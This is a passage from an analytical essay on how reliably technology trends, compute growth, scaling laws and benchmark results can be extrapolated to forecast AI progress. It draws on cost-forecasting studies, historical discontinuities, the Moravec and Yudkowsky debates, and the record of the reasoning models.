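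The laws determine how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but not what that amount will be. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 315 parts per million in 1959 to about 390 in 2011, and its future level depends on economies, governments and inventions such as cheaper solar panels. Popper's argument therefore also applies to a forecast of the temperature in 2100. Climate scientists deal with this by making conditional forecasts, one for each path that emissions might take.

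AI forecasters can do the same, but they have a weaker link between the condition and the result. A climate scientist can use physics to work out what extra carbon dioxide will do, even at concentrations nobody has measured. No deeper theory guarantees that a scaling law fitted to past models will hold for models a thousand times as large. Masrani is right that this is a difference in kind, but Daniel is also right that it doesn't separate all climate forecasts from all AI forecasts. Climate forecasts also depend on the path of emissions, which is a trend, and AI forecasts can use Landauer's limit on the energy efficiency of chips, which follows from a physical law.

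Masrani's argument is also narrower than his rhetoric suggests. He says that Popper's proof concerns long-term predictions about the future of the human species, and he objects to extending trends "arbitrarily far". Neither point counts against a three-year forecast of training compute. His statement that a prediction of AGI within 50 years is "completely nonsensical" does not follow from Popper's proof without the further claim that no evidence available today bears on when somebody will find the missing ideas.

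A forecast's conditions have to leave something to predict, however. Macdonald discusses the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that societies tend to develop their productive forces under normal conditions. A meteor that destroyed all human society would not refute Cohen's theory, because meteor strikes are not normal. But unexpected discoveries are normal in AI research, so a forecast that a trend will continue unless somebody finds something unexpected would almost never apply.

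She can instead make her forecast depend on useful discoveries continuing at about the past rate. This condition concerns the pace of discovery, not its content, so neither Popper's proof nor MacIntyre's wheel example shows that it will fail. Logic does not show that it will hold either, so she needs to know how long such rates have usually lasted in other technologies.

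## How reliably do technology trends continue?

Popper warned that even a very old trend can change within a decade, but he did not say how often this happens. Researchers have measured how often trends change in the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels and beer, and in records such as the tallest building and the fastest Atlantic crossing.

### Forecasts from past dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They forecast each technology's costs from every possible past year, using only the six latest annual costs known at that point. Each forecast assumed that costs would keep changing at the average rate of the last five yearly changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

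They treat each cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. If a shortage makes solar panels 10 percent dearer this year, the usual decline resumes from the higher price, and the price does not return to the old line. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the error of a forecast t years ahead has the variance

K² × (t + t²/m).

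K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has used. In a forecast t years ahead, the t shocks still to come each have variance K², so together they add K²t to the variance of the error. Misjudging the drift adds K²t²/m. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so this part of her error grows in proportion to t and its variance in proportion to t². The two terms are equal when t = m. If she forecasts further ahead than her record goes back, most of the variance comes from misjudging the drift.

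She also has to estimate K, and doing so multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With only five past changes (m = 5), that error doubles.

The formula correctly described how errors grow with the horizon, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks partly add up instead of cancelling out. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring years and found that a single value, 0.63, matched the errors at almost every horizon up to 20 years. But they chose that value to fit these same errors, and the average estimate from the individual technologies was only about 0.25.

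Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their 33 years of data give a drift of −0.10 (a fall of about 10 percent a year) and a K of 0.15. With correlated shocks, t + t²/33 becomes roughly 1.87 × (t + t²/33) − 0.90, which is 23.5 for a forecast ten years ahead. The standard deviation is therefore 0.15 × √23.5, or 0.73. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so its ends are the middle forecast multiplied and divided by e^1.43, or about 4.2.

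| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2014) | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 5 (2018) | $0.50 | $0.25 to $1.01 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 10 (2023) | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.87 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 20 (2033) | $0.11 | $0.02 to $0.59 | $0.01 to $1.07 |

In the last column, the top of the range is about six times the bottom after five years, 17 times after ten and more than 90 times after twenty. The forecast is still somewhat informative at long horizons. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

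Some of the 53 trends changed sharply. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but they left them in the data, so the measured errors include their effects. They concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly drift, so K is about 0.10 for a drift of 0.1 and about 0.40 for a drift of 0.5. The fastest-improving technology in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a K of 0.83. Training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year, faster than anything they tested, so AI forecasters have no reason to expect ranges as narrow as those for polyethylene.

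### Rival laws and expert judgement

Farmer and Lafond's forecaster used a generalised Moore's law, in which progress depends only on time. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, had proposed in 1936 that costs instead fall with experience, by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A law combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

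Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows 25 percent a year, it doubles in about 3.1 years, and a cost that falls 10 percent a year drops by about 28 percent in that time. "10 percent a year" and "28 percent per doubling" therefore fit the same history equally well. The laws' forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. Wright's law is closer to what Popper asked for because it makes further progress conditional on further production.

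Using both laws gives a forecaster little protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their errors and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. The choice of model also matters, and past data may not show which model to use. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that projections differed materially depending on whether manufacturers in different regions were assumed to learn from one another, even when the assumed rate of learning was the same.

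*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to solar power, wind, batteries and hydrogen equipment. When Way and colleagues forecast from past dates, most later costs of solar power, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 percent ranges. These forecasts were conditional on the amount of equipment that people actually went on to install, which a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict.

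Even so, projections made by other methods have missed by a wide margin. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections, by nine teams of energy modellers, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over the decade, and none reached 6 percent a year. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade. Many modellers had also assumed a minimum that solar costs could never go below, but costs repeatedly did. The modellers didn't intend their projections as forecasts, but they made the opposite mistake to the one Popper warned about, because they assumed that a trend would slow when it actually sped up.

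Way and colleagues think the costs of these improving technologies are predictable "even if the specific technological innovations that lead to lower costs are not".

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from trend models with the observed 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's press release about the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' middle forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. But both methods underestimated progress in five of the six.

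This evidence is modest because the longest forecasts covered ten years and the six technologies belong to one sector, where the same government policies pushed several costs down together. Meng and colleagues warn against assuming that models beat experts everywhere. The experts' overconfidence is not limited to this study. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find the true value outside the experts' ranges.

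### Trends that nobody studies

All these tests use technologies with long records, and a technology usually has a long record because it succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 technologies improve steadily for ten years, and 5 percent of those still improving stall each year after that. After another 20 years, about 36 are still improving. A historian who studies only those 36 finds unbroken 30-year trends and concludes, through survivorship bias, that trends are very reliable. But in year ten, each of the original 100 had a 64 percent chance of stalling within 20 years.

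The real data have a milder form of this selection bias. Nagy and colleagues used every suitable series they could find, but required at least ten years of data without a gap, which excludes products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of 66 technologies because costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose by about 13 percent a year in their data. For several decades, American experts underestimated future nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three.

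The 53 that remained are also a narrow selection. Farmer and Lafond label 39 of them as chemical products, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data stops around 1972 because it comes from a book published that year.

Way and colleagues say that for the vast majority of technologies, costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant. For example, companies have captured carbon dioxide for 50 years, and the equipment has not become any cheaper. A technology that has improved steadily for some time usually keeps improving at a similar rate, but most technologies never begin to improve steadily. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have clearly grown steadily. But forecasters chose to study them partly because they had grown so fast, and some of that growth may have been luck that will not last.

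### Jumps and changes of pace

A forecaster also needs to know how often progress jumps ahead of the trend. Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for historical cases and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on 38 trends. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, in trends clear enough to make the jump unmistakable. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one such jump, and 53 percent had at least one when smaller and less certain jumps are included.

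Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a break in a technology trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show that a theoretical limit can turn out to be wrong. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin.

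Some jumps were predictable from another trend. Aeroplanes got faster gradually, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have expected such a jump.

Whether a technology jumped ahead of its past trend can also depend on the curve used to describe that trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates in the same way.

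These figures exaggerate how common jumps are. AI Impacts offered rewards for suggestions and picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequency as a loose upper bound (AI Impacts, 2015). Jumps were also concentrated in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of ships. The two AI trends in the sample, the strength of chess programs and accuracy at labelling images, had no substantial jump. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image labelling.

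Changes in the rate of progress matter more to an AI forecaster than isolated jumps. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that the old rate will resume.

The growth trend in AI training compute broke around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for 123 notable AI models going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, in line with improvements in chips. After that, it doubled about every six months. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected 64-fold growth over ten years. At the new rate, compute grew about a millionfold, so the forecast would have been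 too low by a factor of about 16,000.

An error range based on other technologies would not have included the forecaster's actual error. At the pre-2010 rate of growth, Farmer and Lafond's relation gives a K of about 0.34. With 58 years of data and correlated shocks, a ten-year forecast then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 in natural logarithms. The actual error was 9.7, more than six standard deviations. The comparison is rough, since training runs are not product costs, but an error that large means the range was far too narrow.

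The break also weakens the idea that inputs are safe to forecast because they do not depend on discoveries. It happened because researchers learned that large neural networks benefited from much more computation than anyone had been giving them, and spending rose as a result. Chips did not start improving faster in 2010. To predict the break, a forecaster in 2009 would have needed to foresee that finding, or at least allow for something like it.

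### The Population Bomb and The Limits to Growth

Critics of extrapolation often cite *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. He extrapolated the growth of the world's population, which was then about 3.5 billion and on course to double in roughly 37 years. It reached 7 billion in 2011, after 43 years, so that trend held fairly well for a generation. Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, far fewer than he had predicted.

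Ehrlich wrongly expected food production to fall behind population growth. Farmers in India and Pakistan were switching to high-yielding wheat that Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico, and harvests grew faster than the population. Borlaug had bred this wheat before Ehrlich's book came out, so what Ehrlich failed to foresee was how far an existing discovery would spread.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a report for the Club of Rome, estimated how long known reserves of raw materials would last. A reserve that would last s years at present consumption lasts ln(1 + rs)/r years if consumption grows at a rate r. Oil reserves equalled 31 years of consumption, which was growing 3.9 percent a year, so they would last about 20 years. Five times the reserves would last 50 years. For gold, the two figures were 9 and 29 years.

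The world did not run out of either. Oil consumption grew much more slowly after prices rose in 1973, and companies found more oil, partly because higher prices made the search worthwhile. Way and colleagues note that inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas are very similar to those of 140 years ago. Better methods of finding and extracting fuel have roughly offset the loss of the easiest deposits.

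Besides the table of reserves, the book made its main argument with a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources. In the model's standard scenario, industry and population collapse before 2100. Meadows and colleagues did not offer this as an exact prediction, and the century is not over, so nobody can yet count it as a failure.

Both books support Popper's point that people forget the conditions behind a trend. Ehrlich and the table's compilers extrapolated growth in demand but assumed that supply would respond far less than it did, so the books do not show that extrapolation fails in general. Solar modellers made a similar mistake when they assumed a minimum cost.

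### How many years ahead

Nobody has tested these methods more than 20 years ahead on a large sample. For a product whose cost has fallen steadily for about 30 years, five to ten years is a reasonable limit on extrapolation for most decisions. After that, the forecast range is usually too wide to tell a good investment from a bad one.

Training compute has a shorter record, about 16 years since the break. Suppose its yearly shocks are as large as those in the price of computer memory, where K is 0.38. The 95 percent range then extends above and below the middle forecast by a factor of about 7 after three years, 15 after five and 80 after ten. Extrapolating fourfold yearly growth would give a middle forecast of 64-fold growth after three years, with a range from about 9-fold to 440-fold.

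That range does not account for another break like the one in 2010. One such break in about 70 years of data suggests a chance of roughly 7 percent in any five years and 25 percent in any twenty, although an estimate from a single event could be several times too high or too low. On this evidence, a forecaster can extend the trend in training compute for three to five years if she also allows for a break. Beyond ten years, the forecast would depend mainly on the assumption that nobody will learn anything that changes how much computation is worth buying.

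## How far do compute and algorithms determine what AI can do?

A forecaster could predict exactly how much training compute developers will have in 2030 and still not know what they will be able to do with it. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute fairly tractable to forecast, but find it hard to say how compute will translate into capabilities. Forecasters can infer a limit on what AI can do from a limit on compute only if they know how the two are linked.

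### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes this objection in an imaginary dialogue with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the real Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He extended the trend in computing power and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. One did in 2008, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person.

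Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on three factors. The first is the compute available each year, which grows fairly steadily. The second is how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much compute AGI would require at each level of knowledge, and people know almost nothing about this. Because the requirement falls as knowledge grows, while the supply of compute rises, Yudkowsky is confident that the two will eventually meet and AGI will arrive. But nobody can plot the second and third factors, so even a perfect forecast of available compute would not give a date.

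He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, you would need to know today's minimum to work out when the danger would become urgent.

A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose developers can afford 10ᵃ FLOP today and the amount grows by g factors of ten a year. AGI would take 10ʳ FLOP with today's methods, and better methods lower this by h factors of ten a year. Supply meets the requirement after

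t = (r − a)/(g + h) years.

With a at 26 and g + h at 1, which is Genewein and colleagues' tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, AGI is four years away if r is 30 and 14 years away if r is 40. Forecasters can measure a and g, but they have to guess r and assume that h will stay the same.

One reply, based on the formula, is that when growth is this fast, even a huge error in r may shift the date by less than 20 years. Cotra's estimates run from 10²⁴ FLOP for the computation in a human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution, a range of 17 factors of ten that effective compute would cross in 17 years at that rate. A character in the dialogue defends Moravec in a similar way. He says that AGI is unlikely on supercomputers that do ten million operations a second and hard to avoid on ones that do ten quintillion (10¹⁹). Yudkowsky answers that a range so wide could easily contain the right figure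 by coincidence. He also denies that the brain is a guide to where to centre the range. He argues that if matching a brain's speed made the rest easy, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to the vision and agility of a spider.

His example is weaker evidence against Moravec's forecast than it looks. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that Moravec expected only the most expensive machines, costing about $10 million, to have the necessary power before 2010, and expected personal computers to take until 2030. Christiano reads Moravec as predicting transformative AI between those dates.

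### Hardware, software and chess

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that he would include labour and time in a forecast but put most of the modelling effort into compute. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human labour going into AI by only a few. He thinks that, on plausible ways of dividing the credit, hardware explains more of past progress than labour does. More compute also helps people find better software, because they can run more experiments.

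Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that algorithms can keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant, because those researchers can keep making discoveries. She also doubted that old methods could match new ones with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and asked whether a chatbot built like ELIZA, the scripted program of the 1960s, could ever compete with GPT-3.

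Christiano's figures for chess suggest that both are partly right. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of a thousand. But software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it however much compute they had. The share of progress that came from compute therefore depends on which level of performance we compare, and we can't use any single figure for that share to determine what more compute will do next.

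*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Cotra differently, by stressing that her model covers only one path to transformative AI, which is training a very large model. If researchers find another path first, transformative AI arrives sooner, so her model's probabilities should be too low. This is a good defence of her model as a sufficiency bound, but it means that her model cannot give the date.

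Later events partly support each side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra forecast spending and chip prices quite well, but she assumed algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, when it actually improved by about 200 percent. Her worst error was therefore about the growth of knowledge, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But the new paradigm he expected to make such calculations irrelevant had not appeared by 2026.

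### What scaling laws predict

The best-measured link between inputs and results is the scaling law for prediction error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most common form, which in simpler notation is

L = E + A/pᵅ + B/dᵝ.

L is the model's error in predicting text, p is its number of parameters, and d is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data. Researchers train a series of smaller models and fit the formula's constants to the results.

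Suppose α and β are both 0.3, and the second and third terms are both 0.2, so the reducible error is 0.4. A model ten times as large halves the second term, since 10⁰·³ is about 2, and the reducible error falls to 0.3. A model 100 times as large brings it to 0.25, and no model of any size could get below 0.2 without more data. Training compute is about 6 × p × d, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take the same hundredfold increase in compute as the larger model, but would reduce the reducible error to 0.2.

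The two most influential studies disagreed about how to balance model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data, and as a result several early language models had too little training data for their size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found, in what is known as the Chinchilla study, that the two should grow at the same rate. Later research traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the small models.

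Lourie and colleagues show how much tuning matters. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. Researchers must choose settings before each training run, such as how quickly the model adjusts its numbers. When Lourie and colleagues tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. A scaling law describes the best that developers can do with a given recipe, and they can miss it if they tune their models badly. For well-tuned models, it predicts the error of a larger model trained in the same way, although small mistakes in the fit grow with the distance extrapolated.

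### From prediction error to skills

Forecasters can know that a future model's prediction error will fall by 10 percent without knowing whether the model will be able to find a legal precedent. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew attention to how models' error can be predictable while their skills are surprising. One of their examples was adding three-digit numbers. Prediction error fell smoothly as versions of GPT-3 got larger, but the smaller versions almost always failed at this task, while the largest got about 80 percent right.

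The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues described an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 percent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 3, 35 and 90 percent. Scoring only whole answers can therefore make steady improvement on single tokens look like a sudden leap.

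This explains how a forecaster might predict some jumps, but only on tasks she already knows to measure. Users also usually need the whole answer to be right, so a jump matters to them even if it comes from the scoring. The dispute has mostly ended. Lourie and colleagues summarise the later research as showing that well-chosen measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity.

They also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same prediction error have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size and design. Prediction error can therefore indicate that two models will be equally capable, but somebody has to train and test one to find out what they can do. Developers also change their data from one generation of models to the next, and then equal prediction error no longer implies equal capabilities.

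### Predicting benchmark results

Recent studies disagree about whether researchers can predict benchmark scores directly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that in only 39 percent of cases did scores, after a suitable transformation, closely follow a linear scaling law. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple formula accurately related training compute to final benchmark accuracy.

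Part of the explanation may be how similar the models in a study are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple formulas often work under controlled conditions. But developers train models further after they have learned to predict text, for example to follow instructions, and this "post-training" can change scores a lot without any change in pretraining compute. The study therefore uses a varied collection of models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, a boundary close to the best scores that models reach after post-training. This is a kind of bounded extrapolation, but a new post-training method could move the boundary.

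*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of earlier models instead of fitting a formula, because some skills improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions of accuracy had an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the usual S-shaped curve. The network extrapolates from scores a model has already achieved, so it offers little help with the tasks that worry Erdil, on which every model still scores close to zero.

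### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues get a steadier measure by combining benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

The number s describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an s of 3, GPT-4 would score 23 percent and GPT-5 88 percent. If the difficulty were 3, they would score about 1 and 26 percent. The first benchmark will soon be too easy to measure progress and the second was too hard for GPT-4, but scores from models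 tested on both place the two benchmarks on the same scale. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores. C and D affect the scores only through the difference between them, so Ho and colleagues set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The capability calculation does not use training compute or release dates, so the method does not build in this relationship. Compute may not have caused the whole rise, because newer models have also had better methods. The figures imply that, if methods stay the same, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

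Ho and colleagues also found that METR's time horizon grows about 40-fold for each unit of capability. Together, the two figures imply that ten times the training compute would make the time horizon about four times as long if methods stayed the same. Progress that looks linear on the capability scale therefore looks exponential when measured by time horizon, so a forecaster cannot tell from the shape of a capability curve alone how much the progress will matter in practice.

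Models with the same overall score can also differ in what they do well. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for 71 percent of the variation on average. The scale is therefore better for tracking AI as a whole than for predicting whether a model will have a particular skill. Ho and colleagues also think the scale probably exaggerates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

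### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. Developers make such models by adding reinforcement learning after the usual training. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can abandon a mistaken approach and start again.

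A model that reasons before answering needs extra computation every time somebody uses it, and its training compute doesn't include this. Producing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

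OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, did not reason in this way. Ho and colleagues put its capability at 2.09, below o1's 2.28. GPT-5, released that August, reaches 2.65 in its high reasoning setting, although Epoch AI has estimated that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. With unchanged methods, a rise from 2.09 to 2.65 would take about 28 times the training compute, or between 16 and 106 times, depending on the family of models used to estimate the effect of compute. Methods had improved in the meantime, but at their average rate of improvement they would have added only about 0.15 units in six months. A forecaster who knew GPT-5's training compute in advance and relied on the earlier relationship between compute and capability would have expected a much weaker model.

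How surprising this was depends on the measure. Erdil cites the leap in mathematics scores as a discontinuity and expects many more in the next decade. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend on the combined scale in September 2024, just before the reasoning models arrived, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Astral Codex Ten treats the change as a "kink" in the trend and does not think it was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

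### Where algorithmic progress came from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use its training compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. But the two models' designs are not very different, so it is hard to see where so large a gain could have come from.

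Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer features one at a time with older ones. Most of the features had each cut the compute required by less than half. Multiplying the individual gains together suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the gains overlapped, and the combined features achieved only 7.9-fold. Even with other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

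They then compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design for processing text, at a range of sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A scaling law shows why the efficiency gap between an old design and a new one widens as compute grows. Suppose the reducible error falls in proportion to c^(−u) for the old design and c^(−v) for the new one, where c is training compute and v is larger than u. The new design's efficiency advantage then grows in proportion to c^(1 − u/v). If u is 0.10 and v is 0.125, each tenfold increase in compute raises that advantage by a factor of 10⁰·², or about 1.6. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, measured efficiency would rise by roughly a third every year even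 without new discoveries.

When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and correcting the balance between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, accounted for a further factor of 3.7. All the other innovations they counted together contributed a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes made up 88 percent of the total.

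If that is right, algorithmic progress looked steady because compute grew steadily and made a few old discoveries more valuable. Genewein and colleagues suggest instead that many small discoveries averaged out, and the comparison with Knight's champagne bottles relied on the same explanation. The forecast would then depend more on compute and, in the short run, less on future discoveries, since developers could keep gaining from the transformer by training larger models. In the example above, if growth in training compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the yearly gain in efficiency would also fall, from about 32 to 15 percent. A forecaster who treats the two rates as independent would underestimate the slowdown.

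Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress across the same new models can look exponential compared with an LSTM and be zero compared with a transformer.

Epoch AI finds the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as much. They also largely left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers an important part of the explanation. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Better data would also explain why capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Innovations that help only at larger scales cannot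 easily explain this.

The 22,000-fold figure may be wrong. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that such estimates are too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if those developers use less. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the yearly rate as much as nine times slower.

### Broken bounds or a poor measure of input

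The input bounds still hold for reasoning models, since a model that takes less training compute than its predecessor cannot exceed a forecast of the largest possible training run. Sufficiency bounds also hold, because new methods can only lower the compute that an ability requires. The forecasts that failed treated training compute as a limit on what a model could do.

A forecaster could avoid that mistake by counting all the compute a company has, including what it uses to run models and to produce training data. That total would include the compute used for reasoning models even if she had not foreseen them. But it would not show what the company could achieve with its compute. To claim that AI will be unable to do something by 2030, a forecaster has to assume a limit on how efficient methods can become by then. Physical limits are much too distant to justify such an assumption, so Yudkowsky's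 objection stands on this point.

Effective compute seems to avoid the problem, and Astral Codex Ten counts it in Cotra's favour that progress since 2020 has remained measurable this way. This is partly true by definition. When a model does better than its training compute explains, analysts record the difference as algorithmic progress, whether it came from a new design, cleaner data or longer reasoning. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the number b absorbs all of these, so almost any discovery would fit. But if b had jumped or stopped rising, the trend in capability would have broken badly. The small error in the extrapolation from September 2024 is real evidence that this did not happen, but it covers only one year and one surprise.

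## How AI forecasts and their ranges have fared

Forecast ranges should be judged by how often outcomes fall outside them. The record for AI is short. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and most of those that have come due were made no more than about three years ahead.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's research group had compiled one of the benchmarks, MATH, from competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them, and at least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless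 because it was so far beyond what models could do.

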